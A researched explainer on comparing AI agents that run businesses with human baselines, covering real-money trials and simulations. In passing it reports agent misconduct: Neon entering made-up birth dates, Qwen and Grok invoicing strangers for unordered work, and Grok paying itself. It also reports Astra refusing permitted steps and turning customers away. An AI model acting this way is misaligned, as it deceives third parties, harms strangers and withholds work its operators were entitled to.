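# Human baselines for AI agents that build and run businesses

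## What does it mean to compare an AI agent's business with a human's?

Since 2023, companies, researchers and hobbyists have been giving AI models money and telling them to start or run a business. Some tests run in a simulated market and cover a year of trading. Others use real money and customers, and last from a day to a few months. To interpret the results, readers need a human baseline, which is how people perform on the same task or a comparable one.

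Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 started each business with $1,000 in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model lost an average of $203 per business. To judge whether that is a bad result, we need to know how people do with the same money, over the same days and under the same rules. A person who opens a shop also pays for a website and advertising before the first customers come, so some people would have lost more than the model did. Others might have doubled their money.

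An agent is an AI model that acts on its own over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email, code and a bank account. A chatbot waits for a new question after each answer, while an agent checks the result of each action and chooses the next, and may continue for days. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and the same model can do better or worse in a different harness. A run is one complete attempt at the task by an agent or a person.

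Most tests of AI models have an answer key, such as the solution to a maths problem or a set of checks that code must pass. An open-ended economic task is an instruction to make money or grow a business, with no fixed method or correct answer. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), for example, seven agents each got $300, a computer and the directive to "make as much money as possible". Nobody knows the most that anyone could have made with $300 that week, so the agents' earnings can't be scored against a maximum. Grading their methods instead doesn't help much, since two sensible businesses may share almost no steps.

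### Founding, taking over and simulating

Discussions of these tests often treat three tasks as one, though each calls for a different human comparison. One is founding a business from an idea, as in Make Me a Million-Bench, where the agents also decide what to sell. The appropriate comparison is with founders who start with the same money and no customers, and who may also have no results after three days.

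An agent that takes over a working business is better compared with a hired manager than with a founder, because somebody else has already had the idea, built the product and found the first users. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent received $350, a live iPhone app with 61 users, and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The agent deserves credit only for the change, which is at most five users, and a live app may well gain a few users in a day without anyone working on it.

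Some agents run businesses in simulations with fixed rules. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. The designers decide how customers respond to price, season and weather, and they can restart the year as often as they like. In principle this makes the human comparison easy, because a person could run the same simulation. The accounts of a real vending company would be much less useful for comparison, since real customers and suppliers do not follow the simulation's rules.

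### What the score counts

People who agree on the task can still disagree about who did better, because a business can be scored in several ways. Revenue is what customers paid. Profit is revenue minus the cost of earning it. The cash balance is the money in the account on the last day, whatever its source, and net worth is that cash plus everything else the business owns, minus what it owes. Survival means only that the business is still operating at the end of the horizon, the length of time after which the testers score it. The survival rate is the share of businesses still operating then, out of a group that started together.

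Two hypothetical shops each have $1,000 to start and 90 days to trade. Shop A borrows $500, advertises heavily and sells everything it buys. Shop B borrows nothing, buys $800 of goods and sells half of them.

| After 90 days | Shop A | Shop B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,000 | $900 | A |
| Cost of the goods sold | $2,200 | $400 | |
| Advertising | $1,000 | $300 | |
| Profit | −$200 | $200 | B |
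| Cash balance | $1,300 | $800 | A |
| Unsold goods, at cost | $0 | $400 | |
| Debt | $500 | $0 | |
| Net worth | $800 | $1,200 | B |
| Survival | open | open | level |

Shop A has higher revenue and more cash, while Shop B has higher profit and net worth. Shop B made a profit even though it ended with $800 in the bank, like the agent at the start of this section. That profit depends on the unsold goods being worth what they cost. If nobody buys them, Shop B has also lost $200, and the two shops tie on profit and net worth.

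The choice of which costs to include can matter even more. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent about $360 on real-world transactions, and their models cost about $2,800 to run. Including the model fees raises the experiment's loss from about $360 to nearly $3,200. In the app experiment, the agent's accounts fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, but the title gives a loss of $447, which must include costs the agent did not pay from those accounts. Faisal notes that the losses in Make Me a Million-Bench leave out computing costs.

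A human founder's unpaid hours are also a hidden cost. Someone who clears $500 from a month of full-time work has made a profit on paper, but would have earned more in almost any job. A comparison favors the founder if it counts the cost of the agent's computing but not the founder's labor, and favors the agent if it does the reverse.

### Four reference points

The do-nothing baseline is the score of an operator who keeps the starting money and does not trade. Comparing a business's score with it shows whether trading helped. This baseline can be hard to beat with real money. All fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money, so an operator who left the $1,000 alone would have come first.

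In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, an agent that does nothing goes bankrupt. It starts with $500 and owes a fee of $2 a day, which uses up the money in 250 days. Andon Labs ends a run once the agent has failed to pay for more than ten days in a row, so the idle agent's run ends with about three months of the year left. An agent that finishes the year with its original $500 has therefore earned enough to cover $730 in fees, whereas in a test without fixed fees, an agent could get the same result by doing nothing.

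A rule-based baseline is the score of a fixed program that runs the business without an AI model. For a vending machine, the program might reorder whatever sold last week and never change prices. If an agent can't beat that score, its judgment adds no value over a program that costs almost nothing to run.

A human baseline shows whether an agent does as well as the people who might otherwise do the work. The result depends heavily on the reference class, which is the group of human ventures with which the agent's venture is compared. Students with a free afternoon, experienced online sellers and all newly registered companies would give very different baselines.

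An estimated ceiling is the test designers' calculation of what a very good strategy could earn, and it shows how much room for improvement remains. Andon Labs estimates a ceiling of about $63,000 for Vending-Bench 2. In September 2026 the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 over five runs, about a quarter of that. The ceiling is not a human baseline, because no person earned $63,000 by playing the game. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nevertheless treats it as one when it concludes from the figure that top models reach only "a small fraction of skilled-human performance".

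### Stating what people achieve

A human baseline is usually a set of results that has to be summarized as a single number. For example, eleven people might each start with $1,000 and finish with $0, $100, $300, $500, $600, $700, $850, $900, $1,000, $1,200 and $15,850. The mean, the total divided by the number of people, is $2,000. The median, the result of the person in the middle, is $700. An agent that finishes with $800 is far below the mean but above the median. Its percentile, the share of people who did worse, is 55, because six of the eleven finished with less.

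One person produces nearly all of that gap. Without the $15,850, the mean drops to $615 and the agent is above average. Statisticians call a spread heavy-tailed when a few very large results make up much of the total, which makes the mean a poor guide to the typical result. Amazon reports that sellers in the United States averaged more than $375,000 in sales on its store in 2025. But AMZ Prep's *How Many Amazon Sellers Are There in 2026?* lists 235 sellers with annual sales above $100 million, so a typical seller could have sold far less than the average. For an agent's score, a percentile is generally the most informative of these measures, but it requires the individual human results, which can't be recovered from an average.

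### HustleGPT and the million-dollar test

Public interest in such experiments goes back to 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer, told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100, and that its only goal was to turn this into as much money as possible, as quickly as possible, without breaking the law. Fall promised to carry out its instructions, except for manual labor. The model proposed a website that would earn commissions on environmentally friendly products. Because Fall was acting on the model's advice, HustleGPT was not an agent in the sense used here.

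Fall (2023) published the accounts in a Twitter thread. The "cash total" after the first day was $163.84, which was the original $100 plus $100 from an investor, minus $8.16 for a domain name and $28 for hosting. Cash had risen by 64 percent without a sale. In a later update, Fall reported that an investor had paid $500 for 2 percent of the company, which valued it at $25,000 on paper.

The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* puts total investment at about $7,800 after four days and revenue at $130 by 22 March. Publicity probably explains why investment was so much higher than revenue. Fortune (2023) reported that March that Fall's Twitter following had grown from under 4,000 to more than 96,000, and The Hustle doubts that the investors would have come without the attention. On 12 April Fall put the project behind other work, with the website unfinished. Measured by cash, HustleGPT would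 have looked like a great success when it had hardly any customers.

Many people copied the experiment, and a software developer, jtmuller5, kept a public list of 202 of their ventures in *The HustleGPT Challenge*. Of these, 27 (13 percent) had made at least $1. This success rate is a weak basis for comparison because proof of a single sale or donation was enough, costs did not count, and a founder who never sent in proof looked the same as one who never sold anything. There was also no matching group of hobbyists working without GPT-4. The developer's impression, published under the name AI Co-Founded in *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo*, was that people who had hoped for instant riches were watching "a normal startup manifest in slightly-faster-than-normal time".

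Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the more ambitious proposal. Fortune (2023) described it in June, ahead of his book *The Coming Wave*, and Suleyman (2023) set it out in July in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. He wanted to test what a machine could get done, rather than whether it could pass for a person in conversation, as Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. The AI would be told to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" with a starting investment of $100,000. It would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents, which Suleyman described to the podcast 80,000 Hours as "minor human oversight". He thought a system that could do this might be as little as two years away.

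Suleyman treated money more as a measure than a goal, calling the dollar "a unit of measurement of progress" in an interview with Marketplace, *It's imperative* (2023). But the target is ambiguous. To "make $1 million" could mean $1 million in sales, while Fortune's version, in which the AI turns $100,000 into $1 million, suggests a final balance. A shop with a 10% profit margin would need $1 million in sales to meet the first target and $9 million to meet the second. In January 2026, Suleyman was still talking about turning $100,000 into $1 million, with the added condition that the agent do it "legally", according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

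Suleyman's essay doesn't estimate how many people could pass. Early critics pointed out that most would fail. "By that measure, most of us aren't intelligent, either," Hackaday (2023) remarked, adding that a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could probably pass, given enough time. The script is in effect a rule-based baseline, and it shows how much the test's difficulty depends on the deadline. At a return of 7 percent a year, $100,000 takes 34 years to become $1 million. The remark about intelligence is a weaker criticism, because Suleyman's essay describes the test as a measure of what an AI can accomplish, not of intelligence as such.

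Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours, thought that passing Suleyman's test would mean superhuman performance, at least in profit. Suleyman's reply dealt with human oversight and did not address the comparison with people. If Wiblin is right, an agent that turned $100,000 into $300,000 in a few months would fail the test even though it had quite possibly done better than nearly every human seller.

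Published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of Amazon sellers who pass $1 million in annual sales, but the result depends heavily on which sellers are counted. Amazon counts more than 75,000 independent sellers who passed that mark in 2025. Modern Retail (2026) cites 500,000 active sellers on Amazon.com, meaning accounts with at least one piece of customer feedback in the past year, which would make the share about 15 percent. AMZ Prep's table lists about 1.65 million active sellers worldwide, which would make it about 4.5 percent, and 9.7 million accounts registered since 2000, which would make it about 0.8 percent.

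All three favor the humans, since they count sales rather than profit and include businesses that took years to grow. A success rate for Suleyman's test would have to be measured among beginners. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon New Seller Numbers Hit Decade Low in 2025* counts 165,000 sellers who launched a first product on Amazon.com in 2025. Someone would need to identify those who started with about $100,000 and check how many had made $1 million a few months later.

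## How have agents done with real money and real customers?

Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs have given agents real bank accounts and let them trade with the public, though with far less than the $100,000 Suleyman proposed. In the three short trials below, each business had between $300 and $1,000 and ran for about one to three days. None of the 23 businesses made a profit, and no person ran a business under the same rules for comparison.

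| | Make Me a Million-Bench | Bottleneck Labs, one app | Bottleneck Labs, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | 5 December 2026 | by 1 August 2026 | 5 September 2026 |
| Task | Found a business and make a profit | Grow an existing app | Make as much money as possible |
| Businesses | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| Money for each | $1,000 | $350 | $300 |
| Length | 77 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
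| Revenue | $826 | $0 | $0 |
| Loss before model costs | $2,742 | $99.50 | $360 |
| Cost of running the models | not published | probably $347.50 | about $2,800 |

### Make Me a Million-Bench

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for agent-run companies. According to Faisal, the businesses launched on 30 November, each with a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could also start other agents to help them.

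Andon Labs set four rules. Agents could not contact strangers who had not asked to hear from them, had to make refunds easy, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. The ban on contacting strangers prevents spam but also removes one of the cheapest ways for a new founder to find a first customer. A person working under these rules would probably have had to buy advertising, as the agents did.

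Andon Labs lists the sales and the loss for each business, and Faisal gives the revenue. A model's revenue plus its loss is roughly how much it spent.

| Five businesses per model | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Total loss | $447 | $1,013 | $1,282 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
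| Smallest and largest loss | $18 and $254 | $95 and $503 | $130 and $311 |

Astra took first place because it spent the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it turned away customers who were ready to pay because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule very strictly. It also refused to accept terms of service on a business's behalf, though many online services require users to accept them. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that "doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The calculation was correct for these 77 hours, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, also reports Andon Labs' comment that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

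Fable was the only model to sell regularly. Its Rescheck Desk sold four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, for $316 in total. Same Day Funeral Programs took two orders worth $338. The other five sales, four of them at a business called Santa Picked Up, brought in about $44 in total.

The funeral business had the highest revenue of the fifteen and the largest loss. It must have spent about $841 to get two orders averaging $169. Rescheck Desk came closer to breaking even, spending about $450 to get four orders at $79 each. A founder who saw these figures after three days might reasonably close the first business and keep working on the second, but the trial ended before such a decision could affect the score.

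All twelve sales came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7 percent of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks. Each click brought in about $1.10 of revenue, while Fable's spending came to about $2.60 per click. At the human rate, with orders of the same size, each click would have brought in about $2.50, and Fable would have come close to breaking even.

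So a low conversion rate could account for most of Fable's loss. The 4 percent figure is the nearest thing to a human baseline in the trial, but it is rough. Faisal does not say where it comes from, and an average for human-run shops may include many with years of customer reviews. A person with a three-day-old website might do no better than 1.7 percent. The calculation also leaves out the cost of fulfilling the extra orders.

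Neon spent nearly as much as Fable and made one sale, for $128, at a business called ClearLoad. It was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a human. Some of that independence came from ignoring obstacles that stopped the other models. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

It is unclear how much human help the agents received. Faisal writes that Andon Labs allowed none, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it, so people may have completed some steps for the agents. A human founder would not need help with a birth date or a website's terms, because a person has a legal identity. Part of the difference between agents and people in this kind of trial therefore has little to do with business judgment.

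Computing costs could change the result considerably. The average agent in Bottleneck Labs' second trial cost about $400 to run for 72 hours. If each business had cost that much to run, the computing cost would have been larger than any model's average loss. The models and harnesses differ, so $400 is only a rough indication of how large the missing cost might be.

Andon Labs concludes that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Its standard was breaking even, and it did not establish whether people would have met that standard. Five businesses per model are also too few to rank the three models with confidence.

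### One app for 24 hours

In Bottleneck Labs' first trial, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent did not have to find a business idea. The agent, named Saul, took over GutCheck, a diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. It had a Mac with full administrator rights, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Staff had set up the App Store permissions beforehand so that Apple's human reviewers would not delay the agent. The harness kept the model working by regularly sending it a message to continue.

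*GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) gives a longer version of Saul's instruction to grow the business, one that put much more pressure on the agent. In this version, the company would close permanently unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly within 24 hours. Later results and money left in the bank would not count.

The last condition makes scores from the two companies' trials hard to compare. An agent that kept all its money would have won Make Me a Million-Bench but failed this trial. A person following Saul's instructions would also have had good reason to spend the full $350, so a fall in the bank balance is weak evidence of poor management.

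Saul first checked the cash, revenue, users and subscriptions. It found several things to improve in the code, but decided the day was better spent finding users. It then spent most of the time looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot checks kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from creating ads with Apple and Meta.

The harness caused some of these failures. When Saul decided to pay a testing service, TestFi, for 50 new users, the bank's system for issuing cards was broken and the session for the other card had expired. Saul spent three hours persuading TestFi by email to accept a bank transfer. The 24 hours were over by the time TestFi was ready to send the app to its testers, so the five users the app gained must have come from elsewhere.

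The agent caused other problems itself. Saul didn't notice that Chrome was using up the computer's memory, and the resulting crash lost it three hours, an eighth of the trial. In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the app's price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. Making it free improved the odds of getting new users but gave up revenue from them.

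Saul also had unplanned human help. It asked Jeffrey Roberts, who founded an online support group for patients, for permission to promote the app there. Roberts gave it, and when a bot check blocked Saul, he agreed to post the message himself.

The $99.50 fall in the bank balance is exactly the price of the TestFi campaign. The headline loss of $447 is $347.50 higher, and the difference is probably the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs included that cost in the headline loss of its second trial. (Astra's total loss was also $447, but that is a coincidence.)

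The token counts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. Saul's model read 320.7 million tokens, so $347.50 would mean a price of about $1.08 per million. In the second trial, the model fees were about $10 per million tokens read. The prices could differ that much because the second trial used several more models, and companies often charge less for text that a model has already processed.

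Bottleneck Labs asked whether an agent could produce real business results and answered "Not yet". 褚 reports that many readers thought this went too far. They objected that it was a single short run with no control group, and that a human founder could not reliably raise revenue in 24 hours either. Both objections are fair. The trial shows how one agent failed with one niche app and faulty payment tools, and a person given the same app and the same day might also have earned no new revenue. But a person could have logged in to the advertising platforms and would probably have noticed that the computer had stopped.

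### Seven models for 72 hours

Bottleneck Labs improved the tools for its second trial, in August 2026. Each of the seven agents had its own computer, bank account, email address and Stripe account, along with browsing services that could get past many of the checks that had blocked Saul. The prompt was shorter and did not threaten to close the company.

The agents chose services they could deliver by themselves. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software projects for faults, and xAI's Grok 4.5 sold rewritten résumés. GPT 5.6 Sol, again under the name Saul, promised to fix a company's landing page within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages to possible customers and got no replies.

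Bottleneck Labs counts 27,053 actions with tools across the seven agents. These produced 76 views of paid advertisements, 11 genuine visitors and no users. The only revenue was $5 that Grok had paid itself, which Bottleneck Labs excludes. Nearly every agent chose to pause for most of the 72 hours, and Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

We can learn very little from the lack of sales about what the agents were selling, because there were only 11 visitors. If each visitor had a 4 percent chance of buying, the human rate that Faisal quotes, there would be a 64 percent chance of no sales. The agents failed at an earlier step, attracting visitors.

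Fable attracted about 650 clicks in roughly the same time, largely because it paid for them. At Fable's cost of about $2.60 per click, an agent with $300 could have bought about 115 clicks. If its website had converted as well as Fable's, it might have made two sales and still lost money. Click prices vary a lot between products, but $300 clearly allows a much weaker test than $1,000.

Most of Bottleneck Labs' agents relied on free methods instead. They sent 2,797 emails, many of them unsolicited. Staff stopped the Qwen and Grok runs before their 72 hours were up, after discovering that both agents had invoiced strangers for work nobody had ordered.

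One outsider, a developer named Vinh Nguyen, posted on X that Qwen's code-checking service was useful, in return for a free check of his own project. A human founder would welcome such an early response and might spend the next month following it up. But the post earned nothing, so it does not appear in a score based on money.

### Shops, vending machines and a café

The first of the longer deployments had an easier task, running a small vending shop. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic and Andon Labs launched Project Vend in mid-2025, with Claude running the shop in a San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money in its first month, partly because Claudius sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. In a second phase, newer Claude models had better records of what each item had cost, and the shop rarely had a losing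 week.

Both the models and their tools changed between the phases, so the improvement can't be credited to better models alone. A human shopkeeper would also expect to do better with proper cost records. Project Vend did not have a person run the same shop on the same budget.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines run by AI agents at AI companies and related firms. The agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers can send them requests through the messaging service Slack. For a fee, people from Andon Labs may help with ordering and restocking if an agent asks.

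Charging a fee is useful because it puts at least some human labor into the accounts. But if Andon Labs charges less than an ordinary business would pay for the same work, the accounts will overstate the agent's profit.

An office vending machine also has customers from the first day, since they work a few steps away and may find it entertaining to buy from an AI. The founding trials went wrong mainly because the agents could not find enough buyers at a price they could afford. An office machine largely avoids that problem, so its results are weak evidence of whether an agent could found a business.

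Andon Labs has since moved on to premises open to the public, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The company signed the café's lease, then gave an agent called Mona the budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), published on 15 May, covers roughly the first two weeks. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* gives a very different account, in which Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before OpenAI's GPT replaced it.

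Both accounts could be accurate. A new café can be full of customers and still lose money while it pays for rent, equipment and stock, so sales in the first two weeks show very little about profit. Curiosity may also have helped the café, as it did HustleGPT, since some people will visit a café because an AI runs it. The $6,000 loss is also hard to interpret on its own, because it could come from ordinary opening costs that a human manager would also have paid, or from bad purchasing.

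Replacing the model makes the café's results even harder to interpret. Gemini had to start from nothing, while GPT took over a business that already had an address, suppliers and some publicity. If the café does better under GPT, that may be because GPT is a better manager, or because new cafés tend to improve after their first few months. A comparison with a human manager would have the same problem unless the human and the model started at the same stage.

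Several models can't each run a single real café from the same day. Andon Labs' solution, according to ZenML, is to copy a real deployment into a simulation, called a "digital clone", which each model can then run from the same day. A person could run the copy too, but its customers would be simulated.

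## What do simulated business tests use as their human comparison?

Few designers of business simulations have asked people to play them. The human results for the six simulations below come from six people in total. Where no people played, the designers compare agents with a program they wrote or with a calculation of what a very good strategy could earn. Readers can easily mistake these comparisons for human-level performance, as Epoch AI did with the calculated ceiling for Vending-Bench 2.

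### People who played the simulation

In the original Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, the only human player ran the simulated vending machine once, starting with $500 and finishing with a net worth of $844. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over its runs. Taken at face value, these results mean a model was already far above human level at running a small business in early 2025.

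Vending-Bench has only one human player, so we don't know whether that player's $844 is a good, average or poor result for a human. An agent's percentile against a single player can only be 0 or 100. The benchmark's successor, Vending-Bench 2, has no human player.

The most informative human comparison comes from *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and several universities. *MerchantBench* simulates a year of running an online shop. The shop begins with 2,000 yuan in cash and a security deposit of 1,000 yuan. It can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalog of 98,843 real products on the wholesale site 1688. It holds no stock, so when a customer orders something, the shop buys it from a supplier at that day's price. The customer's payment arrives up to a week after delivery. Some orders end in refunds, bad reviews or fines instead.

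Three people who had never run an online shop each completed one full simulated year over five calendar days. They used a dashboard, while the agents used 26 software tools. The people finished with an average of RMB 217,610. The best of the 16 model-harness combinations, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes harness, averaged RMB 59,460 over three runs, or 27 percent of the human average.

Shi and colleagues also ran a rule-based program. Each day it removed products that had stopped selling or had supplier problems, and chose replacements using keywords from the daily market report. It averaged RMB 24,480. All 16 combinations averaged more than the original RMB 3,000, which an operator who listed nothing would have kept, and ten of them did better than the program. Even those ten fell far short of three beginners.

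The people did better because they sold more. Their shops took an average of 9,442 orders, against 1,929 for the best agent combination. Both kept about 49 products listed, and their average store ratings were close enough to have the same effect on demand. An average order was worth about RMB 64 for the people and RMB 61 for the agent, and the agent kept more of each sale as profit (47 percent, against 35). The remaining possible explanations for the gap in orders are the choice of products, the size of the markup and how often the operator replaced a listing.

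The simulator's rules make it important to replace old listings. A new listing takes 14 days to reach full exposure to customers and then gradually loses it. After a hundred days, an untouched listing has lost about half its exposure, and by the end of the year it has about 14 percent left.

The people also adapted to the seasons. In June, the average product they listed was in more demand than 56 percent of the catalog, and in December and January the figure was above 80 percent.

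Several agents did less and less as the year went on. One, using the model Kimi K2.6, concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows. Another, using Qwen3.7-Max, misremembered day 285 as the last day of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days to go. Staying active was not enough to match the human results, however. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct, a simpler harness than Hermes, was active nearly all year and used its tools 7,257 times, close to the human average of 8,311. It finished with RMB 40,890, less than a fifth of what the people made.

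The people and the agents worked under different conditions, which could affect the comparison. Over five eight-hour days, 8,311 tool calls would mean one every 17 seconds, so either the people worked very long days or one click on the dashboard counted as several calls. People also remembered what they had done, while both harnesses compressed the agents' long histories to fit the models' limits. The harness alone had a large effect. Qwen3.7-Max earned 27 percent of the human average in Hermes but only 9 percent in ReAct.

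Three players are too few to say much about people in general, and an agent's percentile can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100. The players were also novices, and experienced online sellers might have done much better. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared models with two senior finance professionals. In its simulation, EnterpriseArena, each player managed a company's finances for 132 simulated months. The professionals scored $152.2 million, and the best model scored $78.8 million.

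The player's job is narrow. The company already has users, contracts and revenue, and the player does not decide what it sells. Each month the player can consult records and forecasts up to 20 times, then take one action: close the books, try to raise money, or wait. Closing the books gives an accurate picture of the company, but the player can't raise money that month. Loans are easier to get than investment but add interest payments, and the money takes one to six months to arrive.

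Scores depend heavily on survival, because a company that runs out of cash scores zero. Only 16 percent of the models' runs lasted all 132 months. A model that built a company worth $150 million in half of its runs and went bankrupt in the rest would average $75 million. A model that averages about half the human score may therefore build companies nearly as valuable as the professionals' when it survives, but go bankrupt much more often.

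### Strategies written by experts

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to represent human expertise. The agent runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in other countries. The products, prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com. The agent must obtain permits, choose stock, set prices and answer buyers while simulated competitors adjust their own prices. The score is net worth after the final day, with unsold stock counted at a discount.

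The 15 models' average scores ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51 percent of all runs lost money. For comparison, Pan and colleagues wrote a set of fixed trading strategies. The strongest strategy estimates demand and the profit from each trade route, updates those estimates as sales come in, and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders. It earned more than twice the best model's average, or more than about $377,000.

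This is a sophisticated rule-based baseline. The strategies use only information that the models could also obtain, which makes the comparison fairer. But the people who wrote the strategies had designed the market, so they already knew which information was worth collecting. The models had to discover this while paying the shop's daily costs. An ordinary trader would have the same disadvantage, and would also get tired, make arithmetic mistakes and sometimes ignore a good rule. The result shows that much more profit was available than the models earned, but it doesn't show that a person would have earned it.

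### How CEO-Bench chose its program

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses a much simpler program. The simulation covers 500 days at NovaMind, an imaginary software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large customers. The score is the cash left on the last day, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

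The program sells three subscription plans at $12, $25 and $55 and targets a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group, $200 a day on general development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It raises spending on support as subscribers increase, and adds or removes computing capacity to match their usage. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising. It never negotiates, researches the market or offers a discount.

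Chen and colleagues found these settings by testing all 24 combinations of two price lists, two rules for choosing customers, three levels of spending and two cash limits. They ran each combination for the full 500 days and kept the best, which finished with $15.76 million. The best run by any model, Claude Fable 5's, finished with $12.63 million.

All 24 trials used the same random seed as the models' runs. A seed is the number a simulator uses to generate chance events, so the winning settings may suit this version of the market better than others. Running the program with a new seed would show how much of the $15.76 million depends on the original seed.

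The search would favor the program even if there were no difference in skill. If the 24 settings differed only by luck, the best would on average be at the 96th percentile of possible results. Each model had three runs, and the best of three would on average be at the 75th percentile. The settings surely differ in quality too, but the published score does not separate quality from luck.

The program also had information the agents lacked. Agents have to work out from sales records which of five advertising channels works best for each group of customers, while the program reads the answer from the simulator's own table. This advantage matters because advertising is one of the few things the program does.

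A first-time human CEO would have none of these advantages. At the program's rate of spending, the balance of a company without revenue would fall from $1 million to the $100,000 limit in a little over four months. A new player who saw this happening might sensibly cut spending, but the designers had already seen that heavy spending paid off. A closer human equivalent would be someone who had played the same 500 days two dozen times and had a list of the best advertising channels.

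The program isn't an upper limit for people, because it ignores large business customers, who account for 71 percent of the revenue in the designers' own estimate of the whole market. A person with experience selling software to companies might beat it easily. Chen and colleagues write that agents face "the same challenges as a human CEO" but report no human results.

### Why the program rose from fourth place to first

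In June 2026, the same program came fourth, behind three AI models. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. In the July version of the paper, Fable 5's best run is 73 percent lower than its June figure, Opus 4.8 has $2.4 million and GPT-5.5 has about $33,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, a new entry, is second among the models with $11.31 million.

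The program's score is $15.76 million in both versions, so it moved up the ranking because the models' scores fell. Chen and colleagues do not explain in the July paper why the scores fell, but the two sets of results contain some clues.

The researchers evidently ran Fable 5 again. The Decoder reported that one of Fable 5's June runs had stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 had answered some requests in the other two. In July, one of Fable 5's three runs went bankrupt and another lasted all 500 days. Scores can vary widely between runs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's other two attempts both went bankrupt around day 190. The June leaders had probably also been lucky, so their scores were likely to fall somewhat.

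Luck is a less convincing explanation for all three falling by more than 70 percent. Results also worsened in a shorter, 50-day test, where GPT-5.5 made a profit in June but no model did in July. Perhaps the researchers changed the harness, or a part of the simulator that the program never uses, such as negotiation or discounts. Or they may have changed the whole market without rerunning the program. The published results don't show which happened.

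The change reverses the main finding, since the three strongest models beat a simple program in the June version and none did in the July version. Anyone who cites CEO-Bench as evidence that agents are worse than fixed rules should specify the version.

### Estimated ceilings

CEO-Bench also has an estimated ceiling of $2.2 billion. Chen and colleagues added up what all 26 customer groups could pay over the 500 days, which came to $6.69 billion, and added the $1 million in starting cash. They then subtracted $2.16 billion in costs and multiplied the remainder by 0.49 to allow for delays, lost customers and difficult negotiations:

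0.49 × ($1 million + $6,690 million − $2,165 million) ≈ $2,200 million

The factor of 0.49 is a judgment, and a factor of 0.25 would have nearly halved the ceiling. The calculation also ignores when the money arrives. It assumes the company starts every research project on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, and spends $40,000 a day on general development. But the company has only $1 million, which the development spending alone would use up in 25 days. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the figure as a rough measure of headroom, not a strategy that anyone has carried out.

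The Vending-Bench 2 ceiling assumes a good strategy for a single machine and is roughly four times the leading model's average. The CEO-Bench ceiling assumes that a new company wins over an entire market and is about 174 times Fable 5's best result. Because these assumptions differ, comparing the ratios doesn't show that agents are much closer to human ability at vending than at running a software company.

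### The comparisons side by side

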